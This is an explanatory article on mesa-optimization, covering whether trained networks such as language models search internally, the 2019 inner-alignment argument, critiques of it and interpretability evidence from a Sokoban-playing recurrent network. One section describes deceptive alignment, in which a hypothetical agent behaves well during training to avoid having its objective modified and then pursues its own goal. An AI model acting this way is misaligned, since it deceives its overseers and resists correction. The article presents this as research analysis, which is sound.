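# Do language models search internally? The 2019 account of learned optimization and the evidence since

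## What the 2019 paper meant by a learned optimizer

Mesa-optimization is the hypothesis in AI safety that a trained neural network may run an optimization of its own. Engineers train a network by choosing a numerical measure of success and running an optimization procedure, usually gradient descent, which adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) in small steps until the network scores well. According to the hypothesis, the finished network may then generate possible actions or answers, compare them, and pick those that do best by a criterion that formed inside it during training. The engineers did not specify this criterion, and it may differ from the measure they chose.

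Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". They hoped it would replace "optimization daemons", an older phrase they found too suggestive of living agents. They described their work as speculative and thought that no system of the time produced dangerous mesa-optimizers. Most of their examples came from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, but they held that optimization could arise in any sufficiently expressive learned system. Whether it arises in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, depends on what those networks compute internally and on what counts as an optimizer.

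### The definition and its four parts

On the 2019 definition, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of candidates for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. The candidates may be outputs, plans, strategies or policies (rules for acting). A navigation program is a familiar case. It generates routes, adds up the travel time of each, keeps the quickest, and contains in its code the rule that less time is better. Taken apart, the definition gives four things to look for in a network:

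- Candidates: the network represents more than one possible output, move or plan for the situation at hand.
- Score: for each candidate, the network computes some quantity that tracks how good that candidate is.
- Selection: the comparison of scores determines the output, so that a change in one candidate's score can change what the network does.
- Explicit objective: the network contains the criterion that generates the scores, and does not merely behave as if it had one.

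A system can have some of these four without the others. A program that lists every legal chess move and plays one at random has only the candidates. A heuristic is a rule that maps features of the input towards an output without comparing alternatives, such as "brake when the light ahead turns red". It has none of the four, even if it works well.

The explicit objective is the hardest part to pin down. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, gave Evan Hubinger the example of a badly written maze program. A variable named "my_utility" holds a function that favors long paths, but a function named "my_maximizer" minimizes it, so the program finds the shortest path although its labels suggest the longest. Hubinger answered that the real objective is the negative of the labeled one, and that a researcher who could read the labels but not the implementation would get it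 backwards. Anyone who studies a neural network could make a similar mistake, because finding that the network encodes path length doesn't show what the rest of the network does with that number.

Hubinger also read "objective" fairly broadly. He counted the game-playing program MuZero as searching over a learned objective, because its hand-written search procedure uses a trained "value network" to score positions. On that reading, a learned function that assigns numbers to candidates can serve as the objective, even if the network contains nothing like a statement of a goal.

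The definition depends on a system's internal structure, not its results. Filan (2018), in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, had argued against saying that a system optimizes a quantity whenever that quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. A bottle cap would count as an optimizer by that test, since far more water stays in the bottle with the cap on, but the cap is a rigid object that does not compare options. Filan credited this example to Abram Demski and added another. Filan's bank balance is much higher because Filan has a working liver, since a dead person earns no money, yet it seems wrong to call the liver an optimizer of bank balances. Hubinger and colleagues reused the bottle cap example and attributed the search to the designer, who looked through possible tools for one that would hold water in. Similarly, they thought that training optimizes image classifiers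 for low error, but that these networks do not, in general, perform any optimization themselves.

On AXRP, Hubinger gave two reasons for defining an optimizer by its internals. First, a network that searches and a network full of heuristics can behave identically on the training data but differently in new situations, which are the ones that matter for safety. Second, nobody can estimate how often training will produce optimizers without some idea of what an optimizer looks like inside, because its internal structure determines how simple it is and how easily gradient descent can find it.

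Requiring internal search makes the definition hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition, and that with the limited tools of 2019 it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one. Filan, reviewing the bottle-cap post some time later, knew of no mechanistic definition that avoided its counterexamples. Other researchers dispute whether the definition should require internal search at all.

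### Base, mesa- and behavioral objectives

The base optimizer is the training process, and the base objective is the criterion by which it selects networks, such as low prediction error (the "loss") or high reward. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer, and its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to choose between its own candidates. A mesa-optimizer is a network that runs an optimization algorithm, and Hubinger and colleagues warned against picturing it as a small agent inside the network.

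Training acts on the mesa-objective only indirectly. Write θ for the network's weights and π for a policy. If the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy by its own lights, then

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

The base objective scores the weights through the policy they produce. The mesa-objective appears only in the second formula, where the network computes that policy. Training therefore doesn't distinguish between mesa-objectives that lead to equally good behavior on the training data, except through gradient descent's built-in bias toward some networks over others.

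A system's behavioral objective is the objective it appears to pursue, inferred from its behavior alone. Formally, it is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover by working backward from the system's actions to the reward they would maximize. Everything has a behavioral objective in a trivial sense, since a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level, appeared to be trying to win. But Hubinger guessed on AXRP that it was a "grab bag of heuristics" with little search and no coherent mesa-objective. Gradient descent had selected those heuristics for winning games, which would be enough to explain why the system appeared to be trying to win.

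Hubinger and colleagues used evolution to illustrate the gap between base objective and mesa-objective. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how successfully their genes spread. Plants follow heuristics that evolution tuned, but humans also plan for food, comfort, company and much else, and hardly anyone cares about the frequency of their alleles. A couple who decide not to have children are optimizing competently for their own objectives but doing badly by evolution's. The group called this an "evocative analogy" that would not survive intense scrutiny, and Hubinger later called humans a rather non-central example of mesa-optimizers. Much human behavior is habit or reflex rather than search.

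Hubinger and colleagues also give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching a door in training mazes where every door happens to be red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. On these mazes, it is indistinguishable from an alternative objective that gives 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may get lost, or it may go to a blue door, as the engineers intended. It may also go, just as skillfully, to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues called such an agent pseudo-aligned because its abilities generalize to the new maze but its objective does not.

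The new maze distinguishes between two behavioral objectives, but it does not show whether the agent searches. An agent that plans a route to the nearest red thing and an agent with a well-tuned habit of turning towards red could both end up at the same object, but only the planner would be a mesa-optimizer. A case of misdirected behavior therefore cannot settle whether the 2019 account applies.

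### Why training might produce search

Hubinger and colleagues gave two main arguments for expecting search, one from generalization and one from compression.

The argument from generalization starts from the premise that any given level of performance takes some minimum amount of optimization, wherever that optimization happens. *Risks from Learned Optimization* measures the amount in bits, following Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). If p is the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, the number of bits is log₂(1/p). Landing in the best 1/1,024 of the possibilities is worth ten bits, because it takes ten halvings of the space to get there. Some of the halving can happen in training, as gradient descent settles on a finely tuned network, and the rest can happen at runtime, as the network narrows down its own options.

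Varied environments make training harder, because it has to produce rules that work in every situation the network may meet. A network that searches needs to find a good action only for its current situation, and it can do so even if nothing similar came up in training. The strongest programs for Go, chess and shogi in 2019 combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search, and the group thought that a network good at chess without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search.

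They put the trade-off into a toy model. An environment has N different instances, each of which calls for a completely different policy. The base optimizer has P bits of optimization power in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Building a network that can apply x bits of search at runtime uses up f(x) of them. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning the network's policy, and they have to cover all N instances, so each instance receives (P − f(x))/N. Runtime search goes entirely to whichever instance the network currently faces, so it contributes the full x. The best amount of search is

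$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \qquad P - f(x) \ge 0.$$

At an interior maximum, f′(x) = N, where N is the number of instances. Adding one more bit of search takes f′(x) bits of training, once. If those bits were used for tuning instead, each instance would gain only f′(x)/N bits. So adding search helps until f′(x) reaches N.

Hubinger and colleagues left f unspecified. For illustration, let f(x) = x² and P = 10,000 bits. Then x* = N/2, as long as the budget allows it.

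| Instances N | Best search x* | Bits per instance without search | Bits per instance with search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,002.5 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 125 | 25% |
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100% |

Search is barely useful with ten instances, but with a hundred it adds a quarter. At two hundred, the whole training budget goes into building the search rather than tuning, so x*, the amount of the budget used for search, cannot rise any further.

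The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size, but even the direction rests on several assumptions. The first is that the instances share nothing, so no heuristic helps with two of them. A good rule of thumb often covers thousands of cases, which makes the effective N much smaller. "Risks from Learned Optimization" also acknowledges that N is vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at different levels. The other assumptions are that f(x) does not depend on N, because search is much the same procedure everywhere; that bits of tuning and bits of search can be added as if they were interchangeable; that the network has enough runtime computation to carry out x bits of search; and that training finds the best x, which gradient descent may fail to do.

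The shape of f also matters a good deal. Suppose that search requires 2,500 bits of machinery before it yields any benefit, so that f(x) = 2,500 + x² for every x above zero. With ten instances, the best search now leaves each instance about 250 bits worse off than plain tuning. With a hundred instances the two are equal, and search is better only above that number. Hubinger and colleagues described their model as a toy with many questionable simplifications, a sketch of the pressure towards search in diverse environments.

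The other argument is that search specifies complicated behavior compactly, and gradient descent tends to favor simple networks over complicated ones that fit the data equally well. If a network is trained on a single, very long maze, a general procedure for finding a path through any maze takes up much less space than a list of every turn. With enough pressure toward brevity, training could produce a network that solves all mazes even though it was trained on only one. On AXRP, Hubinger made the same comparison with a lookup table, which stores an answer for every input and is large and fast, while the equivalent optimizer is small and slow. Search has no such advantage if the task has no structure to exploit, as with a classifier trained on random noise.

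The weak point here is the word "simple". A search procedure takes only a few lines of code, but that doesn't show how compactly a neural network's weights can express one. When Filan asked about this, Hubinger answered "I don't know" and guessed that it would not be very hard.

Humans often act as optimizers, so a system that predicts humans may have to reason about optimization, and it might use the same machinery to optimize. Hubinger and colleagues noted that modeling humans could also help with tasks that are not explicitly about people, wherever humans generated the training data. This bears directly on language models because they are trained on text that people wrote on the internet.

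### What favors search and what works against it

Besides the diversity of the task, Hubinger and colleagues listed features of the network and of the training process that should make learned search more or less likely:

- Reachability works against search when the path to it is poor. Gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, so it arrives at an algorithm only if there is a route along which performance rises more or less steadily. Much of a search algorithm may have to be present before it helps at all.
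- Model capacity favors search. A larger or more expressive network can implement more algorithms, and search may be among them.
- Simplicity bias favors search, for the reasons of compression just given. It can come from explicit penalties on the weights or from the architecture itself.
- Time penalties work against search. If the network has to answer quickly, it is better for training to work out heuristics beforehand. The group mentioned a speculative conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer.
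- Statefulness, the ability to store intermediate results and come back to them, favors search, because it gives a computation more time to finish. Recurrent networks, which pass information from one time step to the next, have it.
- Hand-written search in the surrounding program reduces the need for the network to learn its own.

Hubinger added on AXRP that depth matters in particular, because a network with many layers can form possibilities early and refine them later. A wide, shallow network may do just as much arithmetic, but it has fewer steps in which one result can build on another.

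"Risks from Learned Optimization" did not claim that the networks of 2019 were optimizers. Developers used far more computation to train many of those networks than to run them, and the paper expected that in such cases most of the optimization would happen during training and produce a network of "highly-tuned heuristics". The closest thing to mesa-optimization it identified was in meta-learning, where researchers had trained recurrent networks on many varied tasks until the networks could adapt to new ones without changing their weights. Two years later, when Filan asked how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said "I have no idea" and guessed that most were not.

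Hubinger and colleagues added another reservation in a footnote of the 2019 paper. They were ultimately worried about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assumed that search provides enough structure to expect a coherent objective. They thought this assumption was reasonable, but considered it unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. If search is not necessary, a network without it could still be unsafe, because a large bundle of heuristics could push steadily towards a bad outcome. A network could also search for the best next step in a maze without having a goal that carries over to anything else, if search is not sufficient.

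### Transformers and the tools for looking inside them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two components. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so the vector at "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. A small network called a multilayer perceptron then processes each position separately. Both components add their results to the existing vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes text, while the weights stay fixed after training.

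After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass. To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

The fixed number of layers bears on the 2019 conditions because it limits how many steps a single forward pass can take in sequence, however hard the problem, much like a strict time limit. The limit loosens across many forward passes, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass and can hold an intermediate result, most obviously in models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. Whether a language model is an optimizer depends on whether something in the computation before its list of probabilities generates alternatives and compares them. The list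 alone is not enough, since an image classifier also assigns a number to every label it could give, and Hubinger and colleagues did not count classifiers as optimizers in general.

To find out whether a language model searches internally, researchers have to examine its activations. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), one can think of a network's weights as implementing an algorithm that nobody designed, and the field's task is to work out what the algorithm's parts do. Researchers looking for internal search mostly use three tools.

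A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a piece of information from a network's activations. For example, a researcher could record a maze-solving network's activations on thousands of mazes and train a probe to tell from them whether the exit is on the left or right. If the probe succeeds on mazes it has not seen, the activations contain that information. Linguists and computer scientists used the method widely between 2016 and 2019 to show that networks encode information such as syntactic categories and sentence length. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) look back on that work in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information, because the network may never use it. Sharkey and colleagues likewise note that probes detect correlations and that a causal claim needs a further experiment.

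Activation patching supplies one. The researcher takes two inputs that differ in a controlled way, such as two mazes that are identical except that one has its exit on the left and the other on the right. The network runs on the right-exit maze, but at one place the researcher overwrites its activations with those recorded on the left-exit maze. If the network now turns left, those activations carry information that helps determine its choice. The researcher can repeat this layer by layer to find where the decisive information is. Reviews of the field, such as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), describe patching as the gold standard for attributing causes. Its results still depend on how the researcher pairs the inputs and measures the effect. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that patching shows a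 causal contribution under one particular set-up but does not fully explain the algorithm.

Steering changes a network's activations in a chosen direction without requiring a second input during the test. The researcher typically finds a direction in activation space that corresponds to some concept, often by subtracting the activations on one set of texts from those on a contrasting set, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that the change carries forward to all later layers because every layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it. If the behavior shifts as predicted, the concept influences the behavior and is not merely correlated with it.

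The tools provide better evidence for some of the four parts of the definition than for others. A probe can find candidates, or numbers that look like scores. Testing for selection requires an intervention, in which researchers raise the score of a rejected candidate and check whether the network switches to it. The most convincing evidence for an explicit objective would be that changing only the represented criterion makes the network plan just as competently for the new goal.

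## Objections to requiring internal search

The 2019 paper gives a multi-step argument linking search to danger. Some alignment researchers reply that much of the argument holds without search, so a network that never compares alternatives could go wrong in the same way. Others think search matters but doubt that anyone would recognize it inside a trained network.

### Where the risk argument uses search

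Hubinger and colleagues separated two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a base objective that captures what the programmers want. Inner alignment means getting a mesa-optimizer's own objective to match the base objective. Their argument that inner alignment could fail has five steps, which depend on search to different degrees:

1. Training produces a network that searches. This step is about search by definition.
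2. Because the network searches, it has a coherent objective. The paper assumes this link and does not argue for it.
3. The objective differs from the base objective but leads to the same behavior in training. This can happen without search, since any learned rule can latch onto the wrong feature.
4. In a new situation, the network skillfully pursues the wrong objective. Search makes this worse, but a heuristic that generalizes well could have a similar effect.
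5. A network that understands its own training behaves well until the training ends, then stops. This requires some way of weighing future consequences, and search is the obvious candidate.

The third step has the most support in the paper. As with the red doors, two objectives can lead to identical behavior in training. If a button is the only way to turn on a lamp, a network that maximizes button presses acts the same as one that maximizes light. Another reason to expect a mismatch is that a good proxy reduces the planning needed. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can simply avoid the table leg. Unlike the first reason, this one depends on search, because the proxy helps by saving planning time. Time penalties, which should discourage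 search according to the paper, should therefore also push any mesa-optimizers that do appear towards proxies that require less planning.

The paper's example of a cleaning robot illustrates the difference search makes at the fourth step. The robot's objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well in training, and later it vacuums the soil out of a potted plant. A robot with no objective, only a habit of pointing its nozzle at loose dirt, might do the same to a pot on the floor. But if the pot were on a shelf, only a robot that planned would be likely to knock it down to get at the soil.

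The fifth step, which the paper calls deceptive alignment, has three conditions. The network's objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights, the network must have some model of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. The paper illustrates this with an agent that moves on a small grid for five episodes, the first two of which are training. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. If it goes to B during training, gradient descent changes its objective, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes and then to B, it reaches B three times. An agent that compares the plans will pick the second. It is harder to see how a heuristic would produce this behavior, because training never rewards going to B in the last three episodes.

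The paper concludes that if advanced systems are very unlikely to be mesa-optimizers, and nobody builds them deliberately, then "mesa-optimization and inner alignment are not concerns". Many of the objections are to this conclusion.

### Could the behavioral objective do the same work?

Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", we treat a system as if it had goals whenever that helps us predict it. Hubinger mentioned it on AXRP as one existing approach to defining optimization. On this view, a tree tries to soak up sunlight, whether the tree does the necessary computation or evolution did it beforehand.

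An early critic of the 2019 paper gave the example of a deep Q-network, or DQN, which learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each available action in a game. A line of ordinary code then picks the action with the highest estimate. The DQN plays as if it were trying to score points, although it does not search through future moves. The critic thought that its behavioral objective would keep predicting its play in new situations as long as its estimates remained accurate. A mesa-objective might be less predictive. For example, if an agent plans by searching through a learned model of its world, its mesa-objective is the reward it expects. But if that model is wrong about a new environment, knowing the mesa-objective would be little help in predicting what the agent will achieve.

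One of the paper's authors replied tentatively that any description of a system as an agent with a goal fails in some cases. If researchers know that a system makes decisions by evaluating some quantity, they know to expect failures where that evaluation is badly connected to the rest of the system. The agent with the wrong world model fails in this way. A purely behavioral description does not explain why the behavior was consistent in training, so it is little help in predicting when that consistency will end.

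This seems right, but the DQN is a borderline case. The same author thought it might count as an optimizer after all. It has candidates (the actions), scores and a selection step, and Hubinger's broad reading of "objective" might cover its reward estimates. A network trained to output good actions directly need not contain any such estimates, even if it plays the game identically. The 2019 definition puts these two networks in different categories, though neither is obviously more dangerous.

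A related objection is that inner alignment should include systems that do not search. Critics point to a small feed-forward network, in which information flows only from input to output, that learned to head for the nearest key in a simple game with chests and keys. They count this as an inner alignment failure, although the network does no explicit search. They would restate the risk as a system's capabilities generalizing to new situations while its objective, as inferred from its behavior, does not. This version keeps the third and fourth steps of the argument and drops the first two.

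Defenders of the search-based account argue, with low confidence, that a network without search is more likely to become incoherent in unfamiliar situations, and so to fail harmlessly instead of competently pursuing the wrong goal. This argument depends on how far learned heuristics generalize. Defenders also reply that search need not explain everything a system does, because explicit optimization for a bad goal could cause harm even if it accounts for only a modest part of the system's behavior.

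### Is there a search routine to find?

Other critics doubt the view of neural networks behind the definition. They read the 2019 paper as assuming that a trained network looks messy but is at its core something like a program, in which researchers could eventually find a search routine. Without that assumption, "does it search?" may be a poor question to ask about networks, as these critics think it would be about human brains, though rejecting the assumption does not make networks safe.

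The phrase "explicitly represented" raises a similar difficulty, since it is unclear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The definition also treats gradient descent and a human planner as the same kind of thing, although gradient descent takes whichever small step improves the score immediately, while a person can accept a loss now for a gain next year.

One proposed alternative still looks at cognition and not just behavior, but it grades a system on six abilities:

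- It understands that it is part of the world and affects it.
- It considers many possible plans, including long ones.
- It chooses between plans by their consequences.
- It is sensitive to effects that are distant in space and time.
- It is unified behind the plan it judges best.
- It adapts its plan when circumstances change.

A navigation program is a textbook optimizer in the 2019 sense. It chooses routes by their consequences in a limited way, but it has at most a little of the other abilities on this list. On this view, finding search inside a network would establish only part of what makes an agent worrying. Researchers would also need to know how far ahead the search goes and what kinds of plans it covers.

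### Heuristics that borrow from search

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares a neural network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster has no time to search a tree of possible moves and relies on rules of thumb. Years of play shaped those rules, often through careful tree searches with more time on the clock, so the chosen move approximates the result of a search that the grandmaster doesn't run. With a little more time, the grandmaster might look a few moves ahead in one line, ignoring most alternatives and skipping familiar sequences.

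According to the post, transformers probably work in a similar way, using a stack of heuristics that borrows pieces from several optimization methods. The post contrasts this with a "clean" algorithm, which repeats one simple step and would be easy to write as a short program. Transformers are badly suited to this repetition because they cannot reuse a layer within one forward pass, so an algorithm that needs the same step ten times needs ten copies of it in different layers. The post considers the copies a waste of space, because networks can pack many computations into the same activations and could use that space for shortcuts instead. A reader replied that the same packing might make the copies practical, especially if a general search procedure helped with many tasks.

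The post also argues that the 2019 definition is hard to apply. One could argue that fitting a sparse linear regression is a search for the best coefficients, or that an attention layer searches because it scans many inputs and weighs them. The post proposes instead to assess how well a system can make long-term plans that could end in catastrophe. On that scale, optimization increases gradually, with no clear threshold between networks that optimize and networks that do not.

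Several of its predictions are specific enough to test:

- Networks trained on small optimization problems will not rediscover the textbook algorithms. The example is the knapsack problem, in which one picks the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. A standard method solves it by building up a table of the best value for each weight limit.
- When a general language model such as GPT-3 plays chess, it will not call on an internal optimizer. Most of its choices will come from refined heuristics that it learned from its training data.
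- The same model will use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one tree-search algorithm could play both.

The reader who doubted the space argument also expected a network with enough layers to learn the table method for the knapsack problem. One of the post's authors agreed that such a finding would change their mind "quite a bit", so the prediction is a meaningful test. The second prediction is harder to test because it allows heuristics with "small components of optimization procedures". If a researcher found look-ahead in a chess network, meaning that the network uses information about future moves, both sides could cite the result as support. A shared routine that did the same job in several games would be much harder to reconcile with the post.

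If this picture is right, interpretability researchers should find many partial mechanisms, each tied to certain kinds of input, and some should resemble fragments of search. Patching one mechanism should change behavior in some positions and have little effect in others. Results from toy networks might also transfer badly to large ones. The post compares studying toy networks for this purpose to studying how babies plan hand movements in order to understand how adults would plan to take over the world.

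*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* also predicts that training will favor other mechanisms in most domains. A thermostat, for example, acts on the difference between the current temperature and the desired one. It has an internal target and behaves in a somewhat goal-directed way, but it does not compare plans. The post makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. No shortcut works there, so search has little or no disadvantage, and training's preference for simple programs could favor it. The 2019 toy model has similar conditions, since the instances of a task share nothing that a heuristic could use. Positive results from maze-like puzzles would therefore be only weak evidence about language models, because language has many regularities.

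### Searches that are hard to recognize

*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) raises the concern that a network might search in a form that researchers would miss. People, for example, often change what they search over instead of listing complete solutions and scoring each one.

A network can narrow its search before comparing any candidates by compressing the space of solutions. Chess masters remember positions from real games better than novices do because they store familiar groups of pieces as single units, and this advantage vanishes when the pieces are placed at random. A concept such as a "pin", where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one, leaves out even more detail, since it applies almost anywhere on the board. Suppose a problem has 2²⁰ possible solutions, about a million, and a good set of concepts reduces them to 2⁸, or 256. Finding the answer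 takes 20 bits of optimization, and the concepts supply 12 of them. A researcher looking for a million candidates, or for candidates that look like complete solutions, would find no sign of this search.

A system can also search over constraints. A chess player may begin by looking for threats, because any good plan has to deal with them, and someone planning a distant trip knows that it will probably involve booking a flight, wherever the destination is. The candidates in such a search are threats or sub-problems, which may not correspond to moves or itineraries. They would still count as candidates under the 2019 definition, but nobody thought to look for them.

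Researchers have trained probes to read concepts such as "king safety" from AlphaZero, a chess-playing network. NicholasKees and janus pointed out that such a probe might be picking up something correlated with king safety, such as the number of pieces left on the board. Interventions are also difficult, because it is unclear how to make a network represent the king as safe without disturbing everything else it encodes about the position. A failed experiment is ambiguous too, because the network may propose candidates in a format that the probe can't read.

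*Searching for Search* still suggests some things to look for. A general-purpose search should be retargetable, meaning that it takes the goal as an input instead of having it built in. Even a network with a single overall goal would benefit from this if it breaks problems into sub-problems with their own goals. Researchers might then find one part that represents the target and a separate part that does the searching, and they could redirect the search by changing the first part, as the test for an explicit objective requires. But NicholasKees and janus admitted that nobody knows what form a target takes in a learned search.

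The design of transformers further limits how they could search. A search that evaluates candidates at several stages would have to learn its evaluation function separately at each stage, so researchers might find near-copies of that function in different layers. Work that converts a transformer's intermediate layers into predicted words suggests that the model often has a rough answer early and refines it later. A search might therefore alternate between drafting a solution and checking which constraints the draft violates. NicholasKees and janus also left open the possibility that transformers are "a giant bag of heuristics" and don't search at all.

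The main weakness of this view is that it is difficult to refute. If search can use unknown concepts and range over objects other than solutions, a researcher can explain away almost any negative result. The view is useful only where it makes a positive prediction, and the clearest one is that the search has a separable target that can be redirected.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Another way to frame the dispute comes from Bayesian statistics, and it concerns when the optimization happens. A direct optimizer works on each problem as it arrives. Given a problem x and a measure U of how good each answer a would be, it computes

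$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a\ U(a, x).$$

An amortized optimizer learns from earlier problems and their solutions. Training adjusts the parameters φ of a function f so that its outputs come close to known good answers aᵢ, as measured by a loss L:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i L\big(f_\phi(x_i),\, a_i\big), \qquad \hat{a}(x) = f_{\phi^*}(x).$$

A new problem only requires evaluating the learned function f. "Amortized" means that the computation used in training is spread over many uses. If a direct search takes 1,000 units of computation per problem, while training f takes a million units and each use takes one, the learned function requires less total computation after about a thousand problems.

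Developers can use language models for both direct and amortized optimization. For direct optimization, a developer can have a model write many answers to a question, score them with a second network (a reward model) and show the user the highest-scoring one. The program around the model performs this search. The developer can also amortize the search by training the model on those scores until its first answer tends to be good.

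Direct and amortized optimizers should fail differently. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can find solutions unlike any it has produced before. A direct chess program needs only the rules and a lot of computing time, whereas an amortized one needs to learn from many games. The amortized program's behavior should stay closer to its training data and become unreliable far from it. Those who draw this distinction argue that amortized systems are therefore probably safer, and that alignment researchers should pay as much attention to these systems' training data as to the reward. Critics reply that training data can itself contain dangerous solutions, particularly if a system explores widely while it learns.

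Most machine learning is amortized, so the 2019 hypothesis is in effect that amortized training can produce a direct optimizer inside the learned function. This might happen if the best way to map problems to answers is to solve each one. Proponents of the distinction thought this would be difficult within a single forward pass, which has little room for the loops and branching of a tree search, but more feasible across many passes.

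Skeptics thought it was too confident to claim that a direct optimizer requires loops and branching. That association comes from hand-written search programs, and feed-forward networks can compute a very large range of functions. Some also argued that language models imitate goal-directed people so well that they must do something close to search internally. This argument is weak because a model trained on enormous amounts of human text could have learned heuristics that produce the same behavior.

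Experiments can help distinguish a purely amortized network from a direct optimizer. If a network is purely amortized, researchers should be able to trace a path from features of the input to the output without finding rejected alternatives whose scores affect the choice. Its accuracy should drop as problems become less like its training data, and extra computing time should not help much. In a direct optimizer, raising the score of a rejected candidate should change the output, and more steps should lead to better answers even on unfamiliar problems. Many systems will be mixtures. The Go program AlphaGo used learned networks to suggest moves and judge positions to guide its search. A trained network could combine the two methods similarly, and researchers would then have to establish how much of each decision came from the search.

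## A recurrent network that plans in Sokoban

The most detailed evidence of learned search comes from a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game on a grid. The player moves around a walled area, one square at a time, and has to push every box onto a target square. Because the player can't pull boxes, a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. In the standard training set, each level has four boxes and its own arrangement of walls, so memorized solutions are of little use. These are roughly the conditions under which Hubinger and colleagues expected search to be worth the computation it requires.

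### The network

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced a family of networks called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. The most studied, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. It has about 1.29 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as the smallest version of GPT-2.

Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Each of these numbers, taken across all squares, forms a grid called a channel. The layer updates a channel by combining the numbers at each square with those at neighboring squares, using a small grid of weights called a kernel. The same kernel applies everywhere on the board. The network is recurrent, so its channels carry over from one move to the next. The 2019 paper suggested that this kind of statefulness would favor search.

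Guez and colleagues trained the network by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the game's rules or a search procedure. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of unseen levels from the easiest set. A competing design with a built-in module for simulating the future solved 84%.

The team took what it called a behaviorist approach to planning. It looked for an agent that copes with new situations, learns from little data and makes good use of extra time, regardless of how the agent works internally. The 2019 definition is stricter, but later researchers took the agent's use of extra time as a starting point.

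### Extra time to think

To test the effect of time, Guez and colleagues held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. It then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and found a gain of 4.7 percentage points from six such "thinking steps". A follow-up by an overlapping team, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, lists the solve rates for all three difficulty sets:

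| Levels | No thinking steps | Six thinking steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered (easiest) | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Medium | 76.6% | 81.3% |
| Hard | 42.8% | 49.7% |

Much of the benefit comes from avoiding greedy mistakes. In levels that the network solves only with the extra steps, running it without them leads it to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early and block the rest of the solution.

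The agent also gains thinking time on its own. It sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. The 2024 study recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium levels, most of them starting within the first five steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. They also trained new versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than walking. As that penalty shrank, these agents stood still more and walked in loops less, while the total number of steps spent on the two stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that most loops serve to give the network more time to compute, though some may be accidents.

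This evidence doesn't establish that the network searches, because extra steps could work like extra layers, letting it extract more complicated features of the board without comparing two plans. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at the network's channels.

### Plans that a probe can read

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on their own DRC(3,3). For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both could also predict "never". The probes received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, but they did far better than probes that received the board itself.

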